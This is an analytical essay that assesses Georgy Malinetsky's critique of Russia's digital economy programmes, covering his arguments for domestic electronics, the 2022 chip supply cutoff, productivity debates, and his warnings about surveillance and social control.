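# Georgy Malinetsky's critique of digitalization and Russia's "digital economy" programme

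## Who Malinetsky is and what the Digital Economy programme was

Georgy Malinetsky (born 1956) is a Russian mathematician who heads a department at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. Since 2017 he has criticised how the Russian state pursues digitalization, mainly through the Digital Economy programme, which the government approved on 28 July 2017 by order 1632-r. He argues that the programme copies a foreign agenda and neglects domestic electronics and industry, and that this kind of digitalization makes people easier to watch and steer and weakens thinking and schooling. He objects to the aims of the state programmes and the way officials manage them, not to digital technology itself.

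### Career and main texts

Malinetsky comes from Ufa, near the southern Urals. He graduated in physics from Moscow State University in 1979, went to the Keldysh Institute as a postgraduate, and wrote both his dissertations (1982 and 1990) on structures that form by themselves in nonlinear media. His department works on the mathematical modelling of nonlinear processes. His early research dealt with "reaction–diffusion" systems, in which substances both react and spread. In the seventieth-birthday tribute *70 лет Георгию Геннадьевичу Малинецкому*, Podlazov (2026) credits this work with predicting chaotic spiral waves that experimenters later found and that play a part in cardiac arrhythmias. Malinetsky then moved on to forecasting rare disasters, to a theory of risk management, and to models of higher education and of innovation in the Russian economy. Podlazov is a colleague and co-author,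 so his tribute is useful for dates, posts and books but is not a critical assessment.

Malinetsky also advises the defence sector. In a 2023 forum talk, *Цивилизационные вызовы и большие научно-технические проекты России* ("Civilizational Challenges and Russia's Big Science and Technology Projects"), he introduced himself as a member of the Scientific Council of the Military-Industrial Commission, a government body for the defence industry, and said that this seat and his institute largely determine how he sees the problems under discussion. An undated biography on a physics journal's website, *Malinetskii George G*, also lists him as a member of the Academy of Military Science and of the Izborsk Club, a circle of conservative and nationalist writers and experts. Even when he warns about surveillance, he argues as a patriot and defence adviser rather than as a civil libertarian. He quotes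 President Putin with approval, often to criticise the government's own documents.

Malinetsky developed much of his critique at conferences called "Designing the Future. Problems of Digital Reality". The Keldysh Institute organises them with the Institute of Philosophy of the NAS of Belarus, whose notice *Designing the future. Problems of digital reality* (2019) describes them as annual since 2018. *Collaboration for the Future* (Nikitsina, 2020) summarises the Moscow meeting of 6–7 February 2020 and lists the Russian Academy's Institute of Philosophy as a third partner. On 3 February 2022, the Belarusian ambassador opened the fifth joint conference and Malinetsky gave a talk called "How not to end up in the 16th century", according to the conference programme (*V Совместная белорусско-российская Научно-практическая конференция «Проектирование будущего и горизонты цифровой реальности»*,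 2022).

The founding text of the critique is *Цифровая экономика* ("Digital Economy"), in which Malinetsky and Ivanov (2017) examined the programme about five months after its approval. Vladimir Ivanov is an economist and a corresponding member of the Academy. In 2018 the two edited a collective volume on the "contours of digital reality" with Svetlana Sirenko, a Belarusian specialist in education. Writing alone in *Цифровая экономика, искусственный интеллект, развитие электроники в контексте государственного управления*, Malinetsky (2020) extended the critique to the national strategies for artificial intelligence and electronics. In the 2023 talk, he presented it to an audience concerned with international affairs. A short 2024 monograph treats computing as a factor in Russia's strategic stability. He wrote the latest texts with Tatyana Akhromeeva and Svetlana Toropygina in 2025 and with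 Ivanov in 2026.

### Synergetics and the case for few priorities

Malinetsky's field, synergetics, is the theory of self-organization, which is how order can arise among the many interacting parts of a complex system without anybody arranging it. For example, when a concert ends, a thousand people clap, each at their own speed, but sometimes they fall into a common beat and each listener then keeps to it. The tempo of that beat is then nearly enough to describe the whole hall, which previously took a thousand numbers. A variable like this tempo, to which the rest of the system adjusts, is called an order parameter.

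In his 2020 article, Malinetsky applies the idea to government. He argues that complex systems develop a few order parameters, so anyone steering such a system should act on those first. Citing psychologists, he adds that decision-makers can take only five to seven factors into account. In his view, a government's limited organization, personnel, money, information and other resources also cap the number of goals it can reach. He contrasts these limits with Russia's record. The state had more than 80 federal strategies but no settled view of which mattered most, and the science ministry listed eight priority research areas and 27 critical technologies. He finds it hard to imagine fast progress in eight areas at once.

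Malinetsky's role model is Mstislav Keldysh, the mathematician who headed the Soviet Academy of Sciences and after whom the institute is named. In the 1960s the physicist Lev Artsimovich joked that science was the best way to satisfy private curiosity at public expense, and he held that the quality of the work matters more than the choice of subject. Keldysh replied that scientists should take on large tasks that lift the whole society, and that a country can manage one strategic priority, or two at most. For several decades those two were the atomic project and space.

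According to the 2023 talk, the ministry behind the atomic project employed more than 800,000 people, about 8,000 of them scientists, and the space project involved over 1.5 million people and 1,200 factories. Malinetsky says Keldysh kept the list short because scientists who could organise work on a national scale were the scarcest resource, rather than to save money. By his account, six men sat on the council of chief designers under Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space effort, and twelve to fifteen people decided much of the atomic project. For present-day Russia, Malinetsky proposes two successors to these projects, biology (with new medicine and biotechnology) and computing.

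The theory gives this proposal less support than the vocabulary suggests. In a laser or a chemical reaction, physicists can derive the order parameters from the equations. Malinetsky doesn't derive his two priorities in a comparable way, and his candidates for the leading variable have changed. Malinetsky and Ivanov called technologies in general the order parameter. The 2020 article cites mathematical models in which the key parameter is an economy's readiness to absorb innovations, and notes that about 9 per cent of Russian enterprises introduce them, against 40 to 50 per cent in Germany, Britain and France. In the 2023 talk, he picks two fields. These answers may be compatible, but his choice of priorities rests on judgement. The number of priorities also depends on how the fields are divided. "Computing" in his sense runs from producing silicon wafers to managing information flows, and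 a ministry could easily split it into eight priority areas.

Soviet history also provides evidence against Keldysh's view. The same talk dates the country's loss of ground in electronics to 1953–1964, the years of its first triumphs in space, and Malinetsky wonders whether those successes made the leaders overconfident. A state that puts all its resources into two priorities may neglect a third that later proves decisive. Malinetsky's complaint about 80 uncoordinated strategies is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on synergetics.

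### The programme of July 2017

In his 2016 address to the Federal Assembly, the Russian parliament, President Putin proposed a large-scale programme to develop an economy of a "new technological generation", the digital economy. He called it a matter of national security and technological independence, wanted it to rely on Russian companies and research centres, and warned of cyber threats. The government's text of the programme followed in July 2017 and covered the period to 2024.

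It set three goals, and Malinetsky and Ivanov took issue with each:

- **An "ecosystem" of the digital economy.** Data in digital form were to become the key factor of production in every sphere, and business, science, the state and citizens were to interact effectively, including across borders. The two critics reply that economists traditionally counted labour, capital and raw materials as the factors of production. The programme justified the promotion of data by their use for new purposes, which it did not specify.
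- **"Necessary and sufficient" conditions for high-tech business.** The state was to build institutions and infrastructure and to clear away obstacles. The critics look in vain for affordable credit. By their figures manufacturers need loans at 10 to 12 per cent a year to survive, and high-tech firms need 3 to 4 per cent.
- **Competitiveness on the world market**, for individual industries and for the economy as a whole. In the critics' view this takes unique technology, above all a domestic component base (the chips and other electronic parts from which all digital equipment is built).

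Resolving the objection about credit is a lot to expect of a digital programme, since interest rates depend on monetary policy and inflation. The objection about data is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it does not show that the idea was wrong, because search engines and advertising platforms were already making money from data in 2017.

The programme covered five areas: regulation, personnel and education, research competence and technological groundwork, information infrastructure, and information security. It also named nine "cross-cutting" technologies: big data, neurotechnology and artificial intelligence, distributed ledgers (such as blockchain), quantum technologies, new production technologies, the industrial internet, components for robotics and sensors, wireless communication, and virtual and augmented reality. The text did not define "cross-cutting", but Nikolai Nikiforov,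 then communications minister, explained that such a technology is developed once and can then be used many times in various industries. Anyone who shares Keldysh's view would object that this list, too, did not rank its items by importance.

To show how far Russia lagged, the programme cited the Networked Readiness Index of the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meetings. In the 2016 edition, Russia ranked 41st in readiness for the digital economy and 38th for the economic and digital results of using the technology. The programme attributed the gap to regulatory problems and a poor environment for business and innovation. Malinetsky and Ivanov read the citation as an admission that the programme was based on Davos recommendations. They trace these recommendations to Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, and his idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution, in which digital, physical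 and biological technologies merge.

The ranking is too little evidence for that conclusion, because governments routinely quote international indices, and quoting one does not show where a programme's contents came from. The two authors' objection to the index itself is stronger. The index scores the regulatory and business environment, the affordability of technology and the skills to use it, actual use, and impact. A country can improve its score on most of these with imported equipment, so a government that uses the index to guide policy has little reason to ask who makes the equipment.

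### What replaced it

The first version of the programme lasted about a year and a half. On 24 December 2018 a presidential council approved a national programme of the same name, with 1.8 trillion roubles for 2019–2024, more than 1 trillion of it from the federal budget. Its goals were easier to check than those of the first version. Domestic spending on the digital economy was to triple as a share of GDP from its 2017 level, all organisations and households were to get access to a secure high-speed data infrastructure, and state bodies were to use mostly Russian software. The software goal partly addressed the critics' concerns but did not cover hardware.

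Since 2025 the state has pursued digitalization through the national project "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State". The news agency Prime reported on 18 November 2026 that the prime minister had assigned the project to Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko (*Чернышенко будет курировать нацпроект «Экономика данных»*). Prime lists nine federal projects in it. Infrastructure, personnel, research and security continue the 2017 directions, while artificial intelligence, state statistics and "Domestic Solutions" now have their own projects.

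Funding for the Data Economy national project is falling. The technology outlet CNews reports in *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026) that the draft federal budget allocates 147 billion roubles for 2027, down from 169 billion in 2026, and just over 470 billion for 2027–2029 together. Artificial intelligence would receive 8.66 billion in 2027 and Domestic Solutions about 7 billion, or roughly 6 and 5 per cent of the year's total. A few days later, in *Финансирование «Экономики данных» сократили на 28 миллиардов* (2026), CNews reported a cut of about 28 billion roubles in planned funding for 2026–2028, with increases for digital government and cybersecurity.

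### Where the critique starts

Malinetsky and Ivanov give the move to new technologies in government and the economy their "unconditional support", and they welcome a turn from managing money and hydrocarbon exports to managing technology. But they worry about execution. Over a quarter of a century, they write, Russia took many bold decisions, from special economic zones to the reform of the Academy of Sciences, many of which ended in nothing, in scandal or in criminal cases. They blame a habit of making decisions based on general considerations, without enough scientific review. Both men work within the Academy's world, and the Academy lost its research institutes in that reform, so they have a stake in this explanation.

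The article then argues that every economy is "digital" from the start because it deals in quantities (output, prices, stocks of resources). The programme proposes new tools for the old economy, as when the computer replaced the abacus. This is partly a play on words, since most people use "digital economy" to mean one that runs on digital technology, but it tempers some of the excitement and leaves the question of what the new tools are for. The article later undermines the comparison with the abacus by arguing that companies can now create the needs they used to satisfy and that digital technology is changing people themselves, effects the abacus never had.

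Malinetsky and Ivanov's deeper premise is that the economy exists for people, not people for the economy. They therefore judge it by health, education, food, energy and security, whereas the opposite view counts lower inflation, macroeconomic stability and a growing GDP as achievements. They say openly that their premise is an axiom and that they respect colleagues who choose otherwise. They borrow the contrast between the richest 1 per cent and everybody else from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and ask that state programmes serve the other 99 per cent.

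They also argue that the choice is urgent. By their reckoning, two people in a hundred in the leading countries work in agriculture, ten in industry and thirteen in management, and they ask what the other 75 should do. These figures overstate the problem, because many of the other 75 are doctors, teachers, drivers and shop workers. But an economy judged only by its output does have little to offer people whose labour is no longer needed.

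Malinetsky has not always kept to this standard. In his 2020 article he complains that Russia accounts for only 1.8 per cent of gross world product and calls for economic growth through a new industrialization, which is an argument based on GDP. The two positions are consistent if growth is a means to health, schooling and security. In that case, his dispute with the programme is more about which industries would serve people best than about whom the economy should serve.

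## Why he puts domestic electronics before digital services

Malinetsky's view of which industries Russia should build first comes largely from Zhores Alferov, a physicist who shared the 2000 Nobel Prize for his work on semiconductors. Alferov advised Russia to build its own electronics, software and computers, and to use them in industry before services. Malinetsky calls this advice the "Alferov imperative". His argument for it has four premises:

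1. The Digital Economy programme develops services, institutions and infrastructure, and contains almost nothing about production.
2. Military and industrial strength both depend on electronics.
3. Foreign components may hide functions that the buyer doesn't know about, and foreign design software exposes Russian chip designs.
4. Foreign suppliers can refuse to sell.

He concludes that the state should spend first on domestic electronic components. The goal is technological sovereignty, a country's ability to make and control the technologies it depends on.

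### What the programme contained about production

Malinetsky and Ivanov sort the programme's five areas into institutions and infrastructure, and find practically nothing in either group about production, distribution or consumption. For comparison, they cite American statistics that count five manufacturing industries as high-tech: pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, scientific and measuring instruments, communications equipment, and aerospace. They consider electronics the foundation of all five and say development in these industries is blocked in Russia. The same statistics list five high-tech services: business services, finance, communications, education and health care. Malinetsky and Ivanov say the programme is aimed at these services.

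Three of the programme's nine cross-cutting technologies weaken this premise, since new production technologies, the industrial internet, and components for robotics and sensors all belong in factories. But the programme had no plan for making anything under these headings. Malinetsky's 2020 article makes a narrower and fair complaint that the programme hardly mentioned what Russia should produce. The subjects he says it did cover include paperless document flow, telemedicine, smart cities and digital education.

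He prefers Germany's Industry 4.0, a programme that uses computer technology to improve the quality of goods and the efficiency of manufacturing. The German example supports only half of the Alferov imperative. It is a reason to put digital technology into factories before services, but not a reason to make the electronics domestically, because German manufacturers buy many of their chips abroad. A Russian government that copied Industry 4.0 could spend the whole budget on imported robots and sensors.

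### How much of a weapon is electronics

Alferov estimated that electronics determines 80 to 95 per cent of what modern weapons can do. The figure comes from conversation, and accounts differ on the question he was answering. In the 2017 article, the question is how to spend 100 roubles on strengthening Russia's defence, and he replies "only on the component base". In the 2020 article, Malinetsky asks him where to put money meant for computing, and he replies that it should go to the component base "first of all". Malinetsky's chapter in the 2025 collective volume *Технологический суверенитет* ("Technological Sovereignty"), edited by Ivanov, uses "only" again.

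None of these texts gives a method for the estimate, and it is hard to imagine one. A missile needs both guidance and an engine to hit its target, so nobody can divide its capability into percentages. The figure is reasonable as an expert's way of saying that guidance, sensors and communications now matter a great deal. The 2025 chapter offers better evidence from the war in Ukraine, where portable missiles destroy tanks and aircraft that cost hundreds of times more.

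The estimate also doesn't specify how advanced the electronics must be. In a 2023 booklet, *Развитие и освоение компьютерного пространства и стратегическая стабильность* ("The Development of Computer Space and Strategic Stability"), Malinetsky quotes a microelectronics expert who says that the most advanced process at Russian plants such as Mikron, near Moscow, is 90 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). According to the expert, this is good enough for military and aerospace circuits, bank and transport cards, and the internet of things. If so, Russia can meet many of its military needs with chips about twenty years behind the best. Phones and data centres need more advanced chips, so Alferov's figure alone doesn't justify making those in Russia.

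### Hidden functions and design software

Russian specialists use the term "undeclared capabilities" for functions that a supplier has built into equipment without telling the buyer. Malinetsky and Ivanov give the example of a function that lets an outsider seize control at a chosen moment, though they don't cite a case in which this happened. A defence ministry can't wait for such a case, because a chip may have hundreds of millions of elements and no buyer can inspect them all. But the danger is a much stronger reason to use trusted parts in weapons, power stations and government networks than to replace every office computer.

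They also worry about the software engineers use to lay out chips. They write that Synopsys, Cadence and Magma dominate this market, a list they took from a lecture published in 2008. It was out of date, because Synopsys had bought Magma in 2012. The third big supplier in 2017 was Mentor Graphics, which Siemens acquired that year. The mistake does little to weaken their argument, since Synopsys's purchase of Magma left customers with even less choice.

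According to Malinetsky and Ivanov, most other companies use these packages "blind", with only a general idea of the models and limits built into them. They add that Western companies can closely observe the design of all Russian circuits. They offer no evidence that this happens, and a customer can run design software on its own machines without sending the results to the vendor. The designs are more exposed at the next stage, when a firm without its own factory has to send the finished layout to a foreign manufacturer. It would also be simpler for a hostile vendor to stop renewing licences than to spy.

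### The 2020 electronics strategy

On 17 January 2020 the government approved a strategy for the electronics industry up to 2030. Malinetsky was glad that electronics had finally received the government's attention, but he found the document vague where it mattered most. It set targets for revenue and for output per employee, and went into details such as plastic chip housings and new vacuum technologies. He looked in vain for answers to these questions:

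- How quickly, and how far, will Russia reduce its lag?
- How much money will the state provide, and how will it distribute it?
- Which organisations will do the work, and how can others join?

The 2023 booklet raises further questions about what Russia should produce, in what quantity, at which plants and for which industries. These are the right questions to ask of an industrial strategy. A revenue target is a poor measure of independence, because a company can meet it by assembling imported parts.

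He was also uneasy that the strategy allowed foreign manufacturers to join the "consortia" through which the government planned to support the industry. He asked how much technological independence would be left.

His example of the lag, however, is misleading. He writes that Russia was going to build a petaflop computer, which performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, while the United States, China, Japan and Europe were working on machines a thousand times faster. Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2 had already passed a petaflop in 2014. But it ran on American processors, which supports his case for developing domestic electronics.

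### What happened when the supply stopped

In 2004 Yuri Solomonov, the designer of Russia's Bulava missile, wrote that nobody was selling Russia the best chips and nobody would. Malinetsky and Ivanov quoted him in 2017, and his prediction largely came true in 2022. On 25 February, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Taiwanese company TSMC refused to make and deliver processors for the Russian computers Baikal, Elbrus and Skif. TSMC has about 60 per cent of the world market for contract chipmaking, according to the booklet.

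This episode is much better evidence for Malinetsky's position than Alferov's percentages. Russian engineers had designed their own processors, but no factory in Russia could produce them, and the country lost its supply because it relied on a foreign manufacturer. The episode also shows that Malinetsky exaggerated in 2020 when he wrote that Russia had neither supercomputers nor personal computers of its own, since it did have its own processor designs.

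Chinese companies were not a safe alternative. Huawei turned down new contracts and put some of its Russian staff on leave, and others reduced their business in Russia for fear of secondary American sanctions, which punish third parties for trading with a sanctioned country. China has nevertheless become Russia's main foreign source of electronics since then. Malinetsky warns that this kind of import substitution, in which Russia buys in the East what it used to buy in the West, will never close the gap. The events of 2022 suggest a further objection, that American pressure can reach the new suppliers too.

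However, the sanctions did not stop Russian arms production. Middlemen kept finding foreign chips, at higher prices and with delays. Dependence on these chips proved expensive and risky but not immediately disastrous, which matters when deciding how much to spend on becoming independent of them.

A shortage of workers, as well as money, is an obstacle to building an industry at home. According to the booklet, Russian microelectronics employed about 300,000 people in April 2022, fewer than 2 per cent of them under 30, and 54 per cent of companies were short of staff. The industry needed 10,000 new specialists every year until 2030, but low pay and outdated equipment meant that only a quarter of graduates from the relevant universities liked the idea of working for a Russian manufacturer.

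### Whether a latecomer can catch up

Malinetsky and Ivanov's main reason for optimism is the "effect of the second". By their account, the leader in electronics has to try about ten technological schemes to find one that works, while a follower knows which one succeeded and can skip the other nine. They write that Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan took this path, and that it is open to Russia. In the booklet, Malinetsky recalls the saying that the biggest secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible to build one.

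The advantage is real, but it mostly reduces the cost of research, and a follower must still pay for the factory. The booklet puts the price of a silicon chip plant at no less than $2 billion and adds that nobody will sell one to an outsider. An industry expert quoted there expects a company at the frontier to spend $15 billion on a 3-nanometre process, another $18 billion two years later and $20 billion after that, so a follower has to catch up with a leader that is still advancing. Malinetsky partly concedes this in his 2025 chapter. He calls for a "Computer project" on the scale of the Soviet atomic and space projects, and considers it easier than they were because similar systems already exist. But he adds that Russia would have to develop a whole computing environment faster than its rivals, whereas the Soviet projects had to deliver particular machines.

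The Asian examples also depended on access to Western know-how, equipment and customers, which export controls now deny Russia. Morris Chang was a vice-president of the American firm Texas Instruments before he led TSMC, and the booklet attributes 75 per cent of TSMC's orders to the United States. Knowing which machines work doesn't help Russia much if it can't buy them, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips.

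China's experience suggests that export controls slow a country that is trying to catch up but don't stop it. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone without ASML's most advanced machines. But SMIC could rely on older imported equipment and a huge home market, and Russia is much worse placed on both counts.

According to Malinetsky, Russia plans to cut its lag in chipmaking from twenty years to ten by going from 90 nanometres in 2022 to 5 in 2030. He thinks such a leap is possible, and cites the first five-year plans, radar, and the nuclear and space industries as precedents. But an expert he quotes estimates that Russia would need very large investments and fifteen years, compared with the plan's eight, to reach the level TSMC had already attained.

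The booklet also includes some cheaper ideas from A. S. Dmitriev, a specialist in microelectronics. He wants students to design real chips while still at university, which is sensible in any case. He also wants Russian firms to order civilian chips from foreign factories, but that arrangement failed in 2022. His third suggestion is Minimal Fab, a Japanese system for producing small batches on equipment that costs hundreds or thousands of times less than a normal plant. Its results are approaching the best in Russia but are still far from the best in the world. It could supply specialised chips for instruments or defence, but it can't support the mass civilian production that Malinetsky also wants.

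### The case for using technology, whoever makes it

In the programme, poor regulation and a difficult business environment mattered because they kept companies from using digital technology. On this view, the gains come from using the technology, so an imported computer that helps a shop manage its stock better or a clinic read scans faster is just as useful as a domestic one. A state that waits for domestic computers gives up those gains in the meantime.

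Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Malinetsky and Ivanov's own account of the space business, in which Russia had mastered the difficult hardware while others earned the money from its use. They note that the civilian space business earns about $200 billion a year worldwide. Russia led the world in launches, but launches bring in only 2 per cent of the money. More than half goes to information from space and the ground equipment for handling it, where Russia was almost absent. They recommend that the digital programme help Russia enter this market.

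They also want computers to forecast disasters. They cite international statistics that each rouble spent on prediction and prevention saves 10 to 100 roubles in damage and relief, and they put the Russian figure above 1,000. If those figures are even roughly right, delaying this work until Russia has domestic computers would make no sense.

The booklet's list of the world's ten most valuable companies in April 2023 supports the same conclusion. Malinetsky counts eight that are directly or indirectly connected with information and telecommunications. (He also counts nine American companies, but there are eight, because Saudi Aramco and Tencent are not American.) Apple, at the top, designs its own chips, but TSMC makes them. Even Intel, a chipmaker with its own factories, was planning to order 3-nanometre chips from TSMC. No country has the complete self-sufficiency that Malinetsky sometimes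 calls for.

A 2022 article in the Russian journal *Open Education* concludes that adopting new digital technology doesn't automatically make companies more efficient, and that they also have to change how they work internally. In *«Новый цифровой разворот»* ("The New Digital Turn"), the economists Ganichev and Koshovets (2022) recall that after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, international bodies presented digital transformation as a new model of faster growth. Digital technology has since spread almost everywhere, but their subtitle describes a move from talk of growth to a "technological split of the world". Buying the best equipment from anyone makes sense only while the sellers are willing. Domestic electronics protects against their refusal, and that protection matters more for a missile system or a power grid than for a food-delivery service.

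### Have computers raised productivity?

Malinetsky also doubts that computers have done much for the economy. He and Ivanov wrote in 2017 that the use of computers in industry had not yet led to revolutionary changes. In the 2023 booklet he says technology changed much less in the half-century after 1963 than in the half-century after 1913.

Economists have discussed this puzzle since 1987, when Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. McKinsey Quarterly's *Is the Solow Paradox back?* recounts that productivity growth was weak in the 1970s and 1980s, even as computing advanced, and that a few sectors, including technology and retail, resolved the paradox in the 1990s. American output per hour had been growing by about 1.5 per cent a year, but between 1995 and 2004 it grew by 2.5 to 3 per cent a year, depending on the measure.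 At 2.5 per cent a year, output per hour doubles in about 28 years, compared with about 47 years at 1.5 per cent.

The revival did not last. Project Syndicate's *Probing the Productivity Paradox* describes a considerable slowdown in most major developed economies over the following decade, despite impressive progress in computing, mobile telephony and robotics. Malinetsky's scepticism therefore fits the years before 1995 and after 2004 better than the years in between. The slowdown doesn't prove that computers contributed little, since growth might have been even slower without them.

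Malinetsky's doubts about whether computers raise productivity are hard to reconcile with his wish to put domestic electronics first. A domestic chip industry is unlikely to bring about the new industrialization that he and Alferov expect from it if computers do little for productivity. If they do a great deal, Russian companies lose money every year they wait for domestic machines. The technology sector itself contributed to the American productivity revival, which he could cite as a reason to produce electronics, but American producers were at the frontier and sold to the whole world, which a Russian plant making 90-nanometre chips could not do. Retail, a service, was also one of the sectors behind the revival, which weakens another reply he could make, that computers have disappointed because too few are used in production.

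The security argument for domestic chips does not depend on economic growth, because a country may need its own chips for air defence even if they add nothing to GDP. But it justifies a smaller programme than the one Malinetsky proposes. Russia would make reliable chips for critical systems, many of which can use older technology, and import chips for the rest of the economy as long as it can get them.

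## His warnings about surveillance and lost skills

Malinetsky thinks the Digital Economy programme contained so little about production because the Davos recommendations behind it serve another purpose: making people easier to observe and therefore easier to steer. He adds that digital technology weakens attention, memory and schooling, which leaves people less able to resist.

### Schwab's 21 milestones

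His main evidence is a list of 21 technological milestones for the years up to 2025, from Schwab's book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*. It includes a trillion sensors on the internet, the first implantable mobile phone, and internet-connected clothes on 10 per cent of people. Malinetsky and Ivanov printed the whole list in 2017 and concluded that people would lose their private space if it came true. In his 2020 article, Malinetsky added that nothing on the list concerns the economy except 3D printing, and inferred that the West was using computers for social control. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina write in *Искусственный интеллект и революция в культуре* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution in Culture", 2025) that Western elites plan to keep an infantile population in an "electronic prison" without walls or bars, where Big Brother can always find out where people are and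 what they are doing. In their view, the Davos scenario describes this plan explicitly.

The milestones come from the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), a survey of 816 executives and experts from the information and communications industry. Respondents said when they expected each event, with options ranging from "it has already happened" to "20+ years" and "never". The Forum published the share who expected each one within ten years: 91 per cent for connected clothes, 82 per cent for the implantable phone and 45 per cent for an AI on a company's board. Respondents were not asked whether they wanted these changes. *Deep Shift* also lists privacy and potential surveillance among the negative effects of connected clothes and implantable phones, which would be unlikely if it were part of a conspiracy.

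The 2025 article quotes seven of the 21 milestones, and all seven concern internet access, data storage or connected devices. The ones it leaves out include the first 3D-printed car, the transplant of a 3D-printed liver, and driverless cars making up a tenth of cars on American roads. About ten of the 21 would clearly produce more data about individuals, and some of the others might too, since a driverless car records where its passengers go. But Malinetsky is wrong that only 3D printing concerns the economy. One milestone puts 10 per cent of gross world product on blockchain, and others deal with company audits, tax collection and car sharing.

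The predictions on the list didn't all come true either. In 2025 about three-quarters of the world's population used the internet, well short of the predicted 90 per cent, and nobody was selling an implantable phone. The 2025 article calls the date unimportant because predictions usually come true later, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against this reading.

A more modest version of the argument is defensible, because the respondents worked in an industry that would profit from these changes, and connected devices can expose people to observation whatever their makers intended. Malinetsky and Ivanov mention televisions that "spy" on their owners. In February 2017 the American manufacturer Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle charges that it had recorded what people watched on 11 million sets without their consent. However, Vizio sold the data to advertisers and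 others and was not trying to govern people with it.

### Does control require observation?

Malinetsky and Ivanov use mathematics to link observation to control. They write that, according to control theory, a system's observability is a key condition of its controllability. Both terms have exact definitions, which go back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman around 1960. A system is controllable if a suitable input can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the input and records the output can work out its starting state.

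Neither property implies the other. Take a system with two variables, an input u and an output y:

x₁′ = x₁ + u
x₂′ = 2x₂ + u
y = x₁

In matrix form this is x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx, with A = diag(1, 2), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 0). The input pushes both variables equally, but they grow at different rates, so well-timed pushes can bring them to any two values. (B = (1, 1) and AB = (1, 2) point in different directions, so the system passes Kalman's test for controllability.) The output is just x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂, so x₂ can't be determined from the output. The system is therefore controllable but not observable, and the claim is false as a theorem.

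Malinetsky could reply that nobody steers a society by calculating everything in advance, and here the same example supports him. If a controller measures only the output, it responds identically to two copies of the system that start with the same x₁ but with values of x₂ that differ by d, because their outputs are identical. The gap between the hidden variables then grows as d·e²ᵗ, so the controller can't stabilize both copies. With −2 in place of 2, it could stabilize the system without measuring x₂. A government that relies on feedback therefore has to observe any process that would otherwise run out of control, but it can ignore hidden processes that die down by themselves.

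In 2020 Malinetsky reversed the inference, writing of a society that is better observed "and therefore" better controlled. But observation isn't enough for control, because meteorologists can observe a hurricane in great detail without being able to change its course. A government also needs ways to influence people, such as fines, arrests, prices or persuasive messages.

Another difficulty comes from his own field. If a few order parameters govern a complex system, steering it requires measuring only those. One microphone can pick up the tempo of a clapping audience without a sensor in every seat. A government can use opinion polls and price statistics in a similar way. Data on each person are more useful for acting on individuals, for example to sell them things or arrest them.

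### Hypercontrol and Chinese social credit

Malinetsky calls a fully observed society "hypercontrol", a term he takes from the French economist Jacques Attali, who predicted a "transparent world" in which technology leaves no private space. Malinetsky calls this a cultural break for the West, which had spent centuries moving towards greater freedom. In *Социальный и гуманитарный контексты искусственного интеллекта* ("Social and Humanitarian Contexts of Artificial Intelligence"), Ivanov and Malinetsky (2026) quote Attali's forecast that companies will dictate how people live, down to what they eat and know. Ivanov and Malinetsky expect AI to create all the conditions for this.

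As evidence that the world is moving this way, they describe "social rating". They say a person's rating combines tax and police records with purchases, social media activity, surveillance cameras and face recognition. People on the blacklist may get slower internet and may be unable to book a flight or a high-speed train, take out a mortgage or send their children to a private school. They don't name China in this passage, but their source is a magazine-style article on how social rating works there.

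This account merges several separate systems. China has no national score for individuals. The Supreme People's Court runs the best-known blacklist, which covers people who defy a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on it do face restrictions on flights, fast trains and expensive private schools. Sesame Credit, a commercial scheme run by the payments company Ant, took purchases into account, and some cities, such as Rongcheng, tried their own points systems. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of the German research institute MERICS concluded in 2021 that social credit was fragmented and dealt mainly with companies. Face recognition is used largely in policing. Xinjiang would have been a stronger example, because police there have used a central data platform to pick out Uyghurs for investigation and detention.

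Some research supports Malinetsky's fear that people will accept hypercontrol without protest. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and only 1 per cent disapproved. Some respondents may have hidden their objections. Approval was also strongest among wealthier, better educated and urban respondents, which doesn't fit Malinetsky's picture of an infantile mass.

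### Who does the watching

The surveillance Malinetsky warns about in these texts is by Western elites, companies and, in the example of social rating, China. He says much less about the Russian state, and some of it is favourable. In 2017 he and Ivanov supported a network of "situation centres" in the Russian regions, intended to make social and economic processes observable. They recommended such computer systems for managing the risk of social unrest as well as natural disasters. They therefore wanted the Russian government to have the same observability that they fear from Davos. They added, as cautions, that public organisations might use the centres too and that an operator with uncontrolled, centralised information could influence the electorate.

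In 2020 Malinetsky wrote that Russia's digital strategies rest on a concept whose first purpose is hypercontrol. But he treated this as a foreign import, at odds with the real tasks of a separate Russian civilization. The 2026 article says AI greatly strengthens both cybercriminals and security agencies, but gives figures only for the criminals. It calls the use of social rating a matter of "civilizational choice" without saying what Russia has chosen. Ivanov and Malinetsky do describe one way to scrutinize the authorities, using mathematical methods that detect election fraud from published results. They report that government bodies showed great interest in these methods but have not yet used them.

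By 2026 the Russian state had made many of its choices about surveillance and control of the internet. Under a system called SORM, telecoms operators give the security services access to their traffic, and a 2016 law requires them to store the content of messages for up to six months. In Veridica's *The Surveillance State*, the investigative journalist Andrey Zakharov describes later developments, including MAX, a messenger the state promotes. From 1 September 2025 new phones had to come with MAX installed, and courts could fine people for deliberately searching for "extremist" material online. In February 2026 the authorities moved to block WhatsApp completely.

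Russia's electronic register of military summonses, which began operating in some regions in 2025, comes close to the social rating that Ivanov and Malinetsky describe. A man with a summons in the register is not allowed to leave the country. If he fails to report within 20 days, he may also lose the right to drive, take out a loan or register property.

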